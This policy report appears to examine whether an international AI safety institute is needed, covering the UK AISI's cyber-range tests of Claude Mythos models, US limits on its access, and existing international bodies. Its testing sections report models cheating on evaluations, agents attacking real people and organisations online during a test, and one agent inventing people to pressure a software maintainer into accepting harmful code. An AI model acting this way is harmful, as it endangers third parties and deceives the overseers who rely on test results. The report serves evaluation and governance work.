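About 40 of the Taiwanese participants also met face to face. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether a model's output is biased, but they could not agree on who should. This is a difficulty for an institute, because people who distrust companies will not necessarily trust whoever replaces them.

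Other exercises have focused on the public's role. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports on a one-day event in spring 2026 where 99 participants called for a standing UK citizens' assembly on AI. They attended as stakeholders, so their request is weaker evidence of what the wider public wants. Davies (2026), in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, wants such deliberation to be a permanent part of the UN's work on AI.

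An international panel on a safety institute would be practical. Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) describes a global assembly of 105 members who were to meet online for 14 three-hour sessions, grouped by time zone. Members of a panel in the same format could hear the case for national institutes, a network and a joint body, then choose between them.

### What people expect

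Below, "many people" refers to hundreds or thousands of survey respondents, and "a few dozen" refers to some or all of the 11 English and 40 Swiss panel members. Most of the expectations are about AI oversight in general, and people might apply them differently to an international institute.

1. **Independent experts should test powerful AI.** This rests on many people. Majorities agreed in all nine countries polled in 2023, and both panels wanted impartial or independent experts involved.
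2. **Safety should come before innovation.** Many people in the seven-country experiment preferred this, though not clearly in every country.
3. **AI companies should not be in charge.** Many people think so, including most of the Swiss respondents who expressed a view on who should govern AI, though opinion in the seven-country experiment was less uniform.
4. **Oversight should have some force.** In the six-country experiment many people favoured international agreements with a means of enforcement. The idea of an audit body linked to a label comes from the 40 Swiss participants.
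5. **Many countries should take part, including poorer ones.** Broad participation was popular with many people in the six-country experiment. The explicit call to include the global south rests on the 11 members of the English panel.
6. **AI and its makers should be open.** Many people want to know when they are dealing with a machine: 90% of the Swiss respondents said so. Opening a model's records after an accident was the English panel's idea.
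7. **Citizens should have a continuing role.** Only a few dozen people support this one, though both panels arrived at it.
8. **Present harms should count as well as future ones.** Many people worry about fraud, false information and privacy now. The complaint that summits pay too little attention to current harms came from the English panel.

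## How a national institute tests AI models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) routinely does the testing that most people in these surveys wanted. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company's computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

### Getting hold of the model

No British law gives AISI a right to see an unreleased model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The American institute's early agreements, which were not legally binding, illustrate what developers sign. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that promised access to their models before and after release, as Jackson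 (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

Outsiders often can't tell which models AISI has seen. In January 2026 an MP asked whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government doesn't give a running commentary on such matters (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July he told Parliament that AISI did get recent core models early, and that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

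The kind of access the developer gives also matters. Companies normally release a model with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. AISI can switch these off for its cyber tests, according to its *Incident Report* on a test that went wrong in July 2026. Testing with the filters on shows how well they work, while testing with them off shows what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or found a way round them. The drawback of switching them off is that the results describe a version ordinary customers can't use.

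### Choosing a risk and building the test

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has chapters on AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision), dangerous abilities in key fields, safeguards, loss of human control, effects on society, and open-source models. Personal data, the Swiss respondents' most common priority, has no chapter of its own.

Cyber-attacks are well suited to testing because success is easy to recognise. Testers can see whether a model has taken over a simulated network, but nobody can tell as precisely when a chatbot has damaged public debate.

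AISI began in 2023 by asking chatbots questions about hacking, and it built harder tests as models improved. In a capture-the-flag task, a model must find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

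Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real attack combines many, so AISI built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from a first look around to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The testers told the model to carry out the attack, gave it access to the network and let it work alone, using up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

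Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the older model's average. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems there, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial ones.

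In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI noted that abilities can jump like this without a new model release, so a test before launch can soon be out of date.

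With only ten attempts, a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The increase from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would get six or more of those by chance about 18% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement much more likely.

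For a government, though, whether a model can succeed at all may matter more than whether it succeeds 30% or 60% of the time, because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts give at least one success 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A real company might notice the failed attempts and shut the attacker out, but the simulation had no such penalty.

### Who acts on the result

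AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. The government had no power to restrict the model, so its visible response was to warn companies that might be attacked. The week after Anthropic announced the model, the government cited AISI's test in an open letter to business leaders about AI-driven cyber threats. AISI also works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for companies.

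The letter told business leaders that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months previously. AISI had measured something narrower, the length of certain cyber tasks, in human working time, that models could complete 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and in May it still could not tell whether the latest models had started a faster trend. Doubling every 4 months means growth by a factor of 8 in a year, compared with a factor of about 6 for doubling every 4.7 months. Either figure supports the advice to improve defences quickly, but a reader of the letter could easily have thought that AI as a whole was improving at that rate.

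The developer can also act on a result. AISI recommends ways to reduce risks, and according to the government's summary of the trends report, testers and companies fixed flaws before wide release. Anthropic still decides whether and how to release a model. In October 2026 Narayan told developers not to release systems they could not adequately control (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)), but he could not compel them to comply.

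The Commons committee wants to change this by dividing the work. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator could delay or prohibit a release, according to Society for Computers and Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. One advantage is that developers would probably show more to testers who can't punish them, although they might become more guarded if they knew a regulator would read the results.

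### What the score leaves open

The biggest limitation of the simulated ranges was that they had no security staff fighting back and lacked protective software that real companies often use. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected organisation. It plans to add active defences to future ranges.

The score may also be too low, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI expects that it would have done better with a higher limit. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do and so distort decisions about its release (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). A well-funded attacker could spend more on one target than an institute spends on a test.

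Cheating can instead inflate a score. If a model reaches the goal by a shortcut that exists only in the test, its score overstates what it could do elsewhere. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. To detect cheating, testers have to read the records of the attempts, which can be very long.

Tests can also become too easy. AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. A government can infer from a perfect score that the model's limit is above the level of the test, but not how far above it is.

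A score also doesn't show who will get hold of the ability. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026. Governments can use that estimate as a rough deadline for preparing, but it doesn't predict attacks.

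### What national bodies may do

Most other national bodies also lack power over developers. The exception is the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, whose enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began in August 2026. The last column gives the date of each description. Bodies with older descriptions may have changed since, as the British and American institutes did in 2025.

| Body | Main tasks | Legal power over developers | Date |
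|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models and studies risks and safeguards | None; access is voluntary | November 2026 |
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models under voluntary agreements; assesses rivals' AI; represents US interests abroad | None | June 2025 |
| EU: AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, order changes or withdrawal, and impose fines | August 2026 |
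| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Writes guidance on testing and works on standards | None | October 2024 |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Researches testing methods and safer model design, based at a university | None | May 2024 |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Carries out and funds research on AI risks | None | November 2024 |
| France: National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | Coordinates existing state bodies for testing and security | None | January 2025 |

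Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a lawful demand from the Commission could therefore cost a developer far more than refusing AISI. But the Commission's power depends on companies wanting access to the European market. A company could keep a model out of the EU, and the rules may not cover a model it uses only in its own laboratories.

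The AI Office can demand a model, but it still needs people and equipment to test it well. AISI, which has built difficult tests, can't demand models to run them on. Founders of an international institute might want to combine legal power with technical skill, but giving the institute powers like the Commission's would take a treaty or new national laws.

### When another government closes the door

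In 2026 the British institute lost early access to some American models because of a request from Washington. The UK had little warning, although there were signs of a change in American policy that summer. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a new executive order that provided for a voluntary preview of certain models by the US government before any other trusted partner. Ten days after its publication, the administration issued a directive restricting access to Anthropic's models. According to a speaker in a House of Lords debate on 16 June, Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to make its models Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). AISI had tested both before their release.

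The effect on AISI became visible on 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said this was because only a set of American organisations could have the model. Later that month Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had lacked access, but pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

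By 25 September the reason was public. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an unnamed American official said Washington wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

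The American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with this, unless American testers had finished with the model first or officials applied the policy unevenly. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated the request as a threat to AISI's access to both companies' future models, and the British had good reason to worry about that.

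The block lasted about six weeks from the release of Mythos 5.1. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, but spokespersons for President Trump and both companies did not immediately comment (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would again receive the most powerful models before release. The Cabinet Office announced that tests of the latest generation had already begun but did not name the models.

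Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring it about. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He was right to be cautious, because the British and American institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and that agreement did not prevent the block.

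### When a model treats real people as part of the test

A test result is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way outside the test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, like a driver who sees a police car. It might also behave worse because it treats the situation as fictional. Testers who see bad behaviour have to decide whether it would also occur in ordinary use.

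After AISI's incident in July, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this second problem in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the test in a simulation and examined the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar but weaker results.

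Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence that something is wrong with the model, even when the model thought it was in a test. Their findings support that advice, because a model that wrongly takes real people for simulated ones could do the same outside a test. But the experiments were themselves simulations, so they can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

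### When the test itself causes harm

The incident began when AISI compared two cyber ranges by running seven models through them in 122 attempts. The developers' cyber filters were off, and the models had internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents directed actions at real people and organisations online instead of the simulated network. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of the attempts, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

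In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Nine of the 43 attempts with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose two actions came from the same attempt. These rates are less reliable than they look because the attempts were not independent. Most of the trouble came from one agent's long series of actions, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

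AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and later conceded that it had not reassessed it quickly enough as models improved. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some attempts that were set up correctly, so the mistake was only part of the cause.

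The testers stopped every attempt within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The alarm came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not watching the agents as they worked. The test was not looking for such behaviour, and AISI noticed it only when data left its systems, so AISI was generous to itself in describing the behaviour as exactly what it exists to uncover. It is more reassuring that AISI published the numbers and its own mistakes. It has promised live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and checks that agents can solve each task as intended. It also plans an outside review by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models.

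Private testers have had similar accidents. Anthropic traced four incidents to cyber tests that one outside partner had built. The testers had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

### What an international institute would solve or inherit

Most governments see only what the testing country chooses to publish. Members of a joint institute could read the full results and learn about the caveats before writing to their own business leaders. Britain has offered some of this by itself. At the end of November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said he was opening AISI's expertise to other countries (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). A later prime minister could withdraw that offer, while members of a joint institute would have rights under its founding agreement.

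An international institute would prevent the withdrawal of access only if the United States accepted binding limits on its power to interfere. Without them, the White House could ask American companies to keep models from the institute, as it did with AISI. Such a request would do more political damage if it offended twenty governments rather than Britain alone. But Washington said it was worried about sharing models before it had secured its own systems, and that worry would grow with every additional member, especially if China were one.

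An international institute would face the same scientific problems as a national one. Models would still cheat on tests and mistake real people for simulated ones, and success on an undefended practice network would still be weak evidence of success on a defended one. More money would allow larger computing budgets and more attempts, and teams from different countries might spot each other's errors, as they already can in joint tests. But neither the money nor the mix of teams would guarantee that a model behaves the same way outside the test.

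An international institute would also risk accidents, and legal responsibility for them would be harder to establish. When AISI's agents contacted strangers, the body responsible was a British public one that answered to ministers and Parliament. If an international institute's agents did the same, the victims might live in one member state, the computers might be in another, and the institute might have immunity from the courts of both, as many international organisations do. Its founders would have to decide in advance who could stop a test, who would warn the victims and who would pay them.

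## International bodies that already exist and what they may do

An international institute would have to fit in among five bodies that already bring governments together on advanced AI: the Network of national institutes, the International AI Safety Report, a UN scientific panel, a UN conference called the Global Dialogue, and a new organisation based in Shanghai. Only the Network's members test models, and none of the five has any known power to compel developers.

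### How the Network works

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It is based on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit in May 2024, not a treaty. The UK coordinates it in 2026, which includes leading work on shared guidance, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

Members have tested models together. Around the time of the Network's first meeting in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could already download. In 2025, a larger group tested models in ten languages and then tested AI agents. The tests were meant more to compare methods than to judge the models. Small differences in set-up led to different scores, safeguards held up slightly less well in other languages than in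 English, and people still had to check the work of automatic graders.

Two careful teams could test the same model and report different scores. Suppose a model solves a type of task 40% of the time. An institute that gives it one attempt per task will report a score of about 40%, while one that gives it three attempts and counts any success will report about 78% (1 − 0.6³), if the attempts are independent. A minister who saw only the two scores might think the second institute had tested a far more dangerous model.

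The Network's later work deals mainly with problems of this kind. At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, members agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before they build it, describe the method fully enough for others to repeat it, check their results for errors, and state how uncertain they are. They also agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. When they can't, findings can be overstated, as when the British government, in its letter to business leaders, turned a narrow result about cyber tasks into a claim about AI in general.

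AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network finished its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in 2026. The document explains how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, keep proper logs, and get a model to perform at its best, which testers call capability elicitation. It is mainly for third-party evaluators, organisations that test other people's models.

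Members have also written papers on questions they could not settle in San Diego. The Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withholding details such as the data in a biological-weapons test or working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. This is sensible, because criminals could use those details and developers could end up training models on the test questions. But it would also prevent a country outside the Network from repeating the tests that matter most to its security.

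The Singaporean institute looked at the difference between a model and a system. A bank's AI assistant, for instance, includes a model, the records it can read and the payments it can make, so a model that does well in laboratory tests can still be part of an unsafe assistant. The institute discussed how to build test environments that resemble real use, and how to judge both what a system did and the steps that led to it.

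INESIA, the French body, advises testers with little time or money to start from the decision a test should inform, and to ask which results would change it. They can then run a light test and test more thoroughly only if they find something. A small country could follow this advice if it could get access to the model.

### What the change of focus altered

AISI says the Network "re-focused" on the science of evaluation when it changed its name in December 2025. Members now work together mainly on how to test, and less on which dangers to look for. AISI's accounts of the past year list guidance and papers on methods, but no joint finding about a particular model.

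In San Diego, members and companies discussed but did not settle whether an evaluation should use a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants pointed out, correctly, that many evaluations don't measure risk at all, such as those that record a model's score on a public benchmark. But a network of safety institutes would have found it harder to leave the question open, which shows how far the emphasis has moved. AISI now also presents the work as a way to build trust so that more people adopt AI.

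The narrower brief lets governments that disagree about regulation still agree on technical questions, such as how to calculate a margin of error. The American institute has remained a member although its own mandate changed in 2025. The brief is less useful to countries that hoped for early warnings. Better methods help Kenya check results that Britain has published, for example, but don't give it access to results that Britain withholds.

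The Network can't require members to share a model, a result or a warning. Britain is a member, but the US government still blocked its AISI's early access to some American models in 2026. Kenya would have had much less influence in the same position.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, the research summary led by Yoshua Bengio, has appeared three times: as an interim version in May 2024 and as full reports in January 2025 and February 2026.

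Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page on the report's procedures, the panel covers 30 countries, including the UK, and its members include nominees from states invited to the Bletchley summit. The EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also have representatives. The advisers comment to Bengio as the report develops, and everyone is supposed to work towards a consensus. If they still disagree, the report can note the dissenting view. It should also explain where experts in general disagree, and why.

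Governments have more control over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than over Bengio's report. They approve the panel's summary for policymakers line by line, so a determined delegation can weaken a sentence. An adviser who objects to a finding in Bengio's report may have the objection published, but the British summary of the procedures mentions no veto.

The founders probably asked for no policy recommendations because the participating countries govern AI differently. The EU regulates AI models by law, while Britain and the US rely on voluntary agreements. Experts from all the participating countries can agree on what the evidence supports without endorsing each other's policies. If Bengio had recommended licences for frontier models, he would probably have lost the support of several governments.

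### The UN's scientific panel

The UN has its own scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set out terms of reference for the panel and the Global Dialogue in a resolution of 26 August 2025, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025).

Several UN bodies and the International Telecommunication Union reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for 40 places on a global AI safety panel, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The General Assembly approved the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The US and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China, Russia and European allies of the US voted in favour. The vote was almost unanimous among the countries that took part, but 72 of the UN's 193 members neither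 voted nor abstained.

The 40 members serve three-year terms and come from 37 countries. Eight are from Africa, whereas the Network has one African member. China, Germany and the US have two members each. All serve in a personal capacity, so the two Americans could join even though their government opposed the panel, but they can't make promises for the US government.

The panel's mandate is close to that of Bengio's report. The panel documents what scientists agree and disagree about, and must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", in the words of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026). The report reflects a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

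Some of the panel's findings support the case for an international institute. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the two countries account for an estimated 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. The panel describes the institutions that could provide independent assessments as "embryonic". But it does not recommend a joint one, and as next steps it calls for investment in each member state's own capacity.

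The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before making major decisions about AI but may get it too late. The panel's annual reports illustrate the problem. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between one annual report and the next. The panel plans to publish updates and short briefs during the year, which should help, but it still has to wait for others to test a model and publish the results.

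Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. That should make it easier to avoid duplication between the two reports, but it also means that where they agree, they are not fully independent confirmation of each other.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss policy. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

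The meeting ended with a co-chairs' summary, which is the chairs' own account of the discussion and does not commit governments to anything. It describes areas where views were converging, including the need to narrow the AI gap between countries, protect human rights and children, and cooperate across borders. Participants wanted developing countries to be able to build, shape and govern AI, not just have access to it. They called for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions.

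A country would need most of these things to test models for itself, but CADE does not list testing among the recurring themes. The Dialogue gives small states a chance to say publicly that they depend on tests done by others. It would be a poor place to discuss the weaknesses of an unreleased model, because thousands of people attend, including company representatives. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first.

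### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest body is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025. It is the only one of the five with a founding agreement that each member state must formally accept. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that is based in Shanghai and follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

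The first signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so the United States was not among them. Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more states signed on 31 July: Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 signatories.

It is unclear whether the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation is in force. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to approve it and would keep working to launch the organisation, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry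 to notify China, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*.

The Russian business site Klerk.ru, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, gives 26 November 2026 as the date of the agreement's entry into force. But it gives the same date for the Russian decree that accepted the agreement, so it may have confused the two. Multilateral agreements usually take effect only after a minimum number of states have accepted them, and China and Russia alone may not be enough.

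Descriptions of WAICO's tasks are more consistent. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a regional communications body that includes Russia and several of its neighbours, lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making different countries' AI products work together, and supporting open-source AI. Klerk.ru adds sharing technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. The Chinese spokesman emphasised practical help for countries in the global south.

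None of these accounts mentions testing models for dangerous abilities. WAICO's stated aims include promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI, and shared technical standards could later include safety tests, but for now it seems to be meant for spreading AI rather than examining it. That may suit its members, since developing countries asked for similar help in Geneva. But support for open-source AI also makes testing more urgent, because nobody can recall a downloaded model if a tester later finds a problem.

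WAICO also makes the division between the Chinese and American groups of countries more visible. These accounts name 17 of the 38 signatories, and none of those 17 belongs to the Network. A country can join both, and one that did could bring test methods from one group to the other.

### Who tests, who can compel and who takes part

| Body | Main output | Tests models? | Can compel anyone? | Includes both the US and China? |
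|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Guidance, papers and joint exercises | Yes, through members' own institutes | No | No; China is not a member |
| International AI Safety Report | Summary of research | No | No | Both were invited to the summit from which its advisers' countries come |
| UN scientific panel | Annual report and short briefs | No | No | Two experts from each, but no government representatives |
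| Global Dialogue | Co-chairs' summary | No | No | Both can attend as UN members |
| WAICO | None yet | Not among its reported tasks | No such power reported | No; the US is not a known signatory |

The bodies open to both countries discuss AI or summarise research, while the one whose members test models does not include China. This is not surprising, because a government loses little when its experts discuss published papers with a rival's experts. It risks more by sharing test results for an unreleased model, since the rival could learn from them what the model could do in an attack and how to get round its safeguards.

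The Network's lack of legal power limits the EU less than it limits other members, because the European Commission has its own powers under the AI Act. The Network can't use those powers on behalf of other members, such as Kenya or Japan.

### The missing function

No existing body tests frontier models before release on behalf of many states and is required to share the results with all of them. Suppose Pakistan's central bank wants to know whether a model due out next month could break into the networks of the country's smaller banks. Pakistan is better connected than many countries, since it is a founding member of WAICO and a Pakistani expert sits on the UN panel.

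WAICO might eventually help train Pakistani engineers, but the bank needs an answer within weeks. The UN panel and Bengio's team can summarise what researchers have published about earlier models. A Pakistani minister could complain about the lack of information at the next Global Dialogue, but the model would have been on sale for months by then. The Network's guidance would help the bank design a good test, but it would not persuade the developer to hand over the model.

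AISI may well have tested the model already, on a simulated network much like the bank's. It could share its results, but Pakistan has no right to see them and cannot require a test that covers the software its banks use.

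## Mandates proposed for a new institute

Researchers and AI executives have proposed many international bodies for AI, with mandates ranging from summarising research to stopping a company from training a model. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, counted 49 proposals for new institutions. Several of the most detailed date from 2023, when national AI safety institutes did not exist or were too new to learn from.

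*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups the possible tasks into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists know. An AI Safety Project would do research. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do. A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it. The Collaborative is closer to an aid programme than to a safety institute, but the other three cover most of what founders might ask an institute to do. The table lists the tasks by how much power they involve, starting with the least.

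| Mandate | What the body would receive | What it would issue | Usual comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the science | Published research, perhaps also confidential company data | Regular reports | IPCC, the climate panel |
| Do joint safety research | Computing power, staff and access to models | Findings and test methods | CERN, the physics laboratory |
| Set standards | Technical advice from institutes and companies | Rules that are voluntary until a law refers to them | Existing standards bodies |
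| Certify countries | National laws and regulators' records | Certificates for countries | ICAO, the UN aviation agency |
| Verify and restrict | Models, chip records and access to sites | Findings that can halt a model's development | IAEA, the nuclear agency |

### Summarising the science

A few days before the Bletchley summit, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, called for a panel inspired by the IPCC. It would regularly assess what AI can do, how fast it is improving and what risks it poses, and estimate when developers might reach particular milestones. At first it would only establish facts. It would have no power to regulate, and it would leave new research to a network of safety institutes.

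*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, an article on Suleyman's website, lists questions for the proposed panel, such as which models exist, what their technical specifications are, and who is using them where. Published papers alone would not answer these questions, because companies keep much of this information secret. Suleyman and colleagues therefore wanted the panel to respect companies' intellectual property, so that developers would feel comfortable sharing detailed information.

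Suleyman and Dario Amodei, another of the proposal's seven authors, were running AI companies at the time, and a panel that protected company secrets and couldn't regulate would have suited them. Their argument is still reasonable, because companies have little reason to confide in a body that might punish them. But a panel that depends on companies' goodwill would find it hard to tell when one had left something out.

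Ho and colleagues foresaw two other problems for such a panel. First, there was little research on the risks of advanced AI for it to summarise, whereas the IPCC's most recent assessment had drawn on 14,000 papers and the work of 234 scientists from 66 countries. Second, governments might pressure the experts they nominated. Climate scientists can resist such pressure by pointing to an established body of knowledge, but AI researchers disagree about basic questions, including whether advanced AI could cause human extinction.

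A new institute could separate science from policy as the IPCC does, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has already adopted this separation. But the institute would not have the IPCC's access to evidence. Scientists can measure the temperature of the sea without an oil company's permission, but they need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. The IPCC also had a head start, because governments had carried out almost two decades of joint climate assessments before they founded it, according to one critic whom Maas and Villalobos cite.

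The comparison also carries a political risk, since people who distrust the IPCC may distrust an AI panel simply because its founders compare the two. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the American free-market think tank CEI, rejected the whole idea of such a panel and called the IPCC's reports "supposedly authoritative".

### Doing safety research together

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe comes closest to an international research institute. It would have ample computing power, its own engineers, and access to advanced models under agreements with leading developers. Experts from around the world would work there on making AI more reliable and harder to misuse, including by developing better tests for dangerous abilities. The Project would publish its safety findings. Member countries could jointly own any commercially valuable inventions,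 or license them cheaply, which would give more countries a reason to join.

Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and campaign groups to lead the Project, because people in different countries see the risks of AI differently. Membership would widen later, so that developers and governments elsewhere would take the research seriously. The Project would not have to be an organisation of governments, since much of the expertise is in companies and charities.

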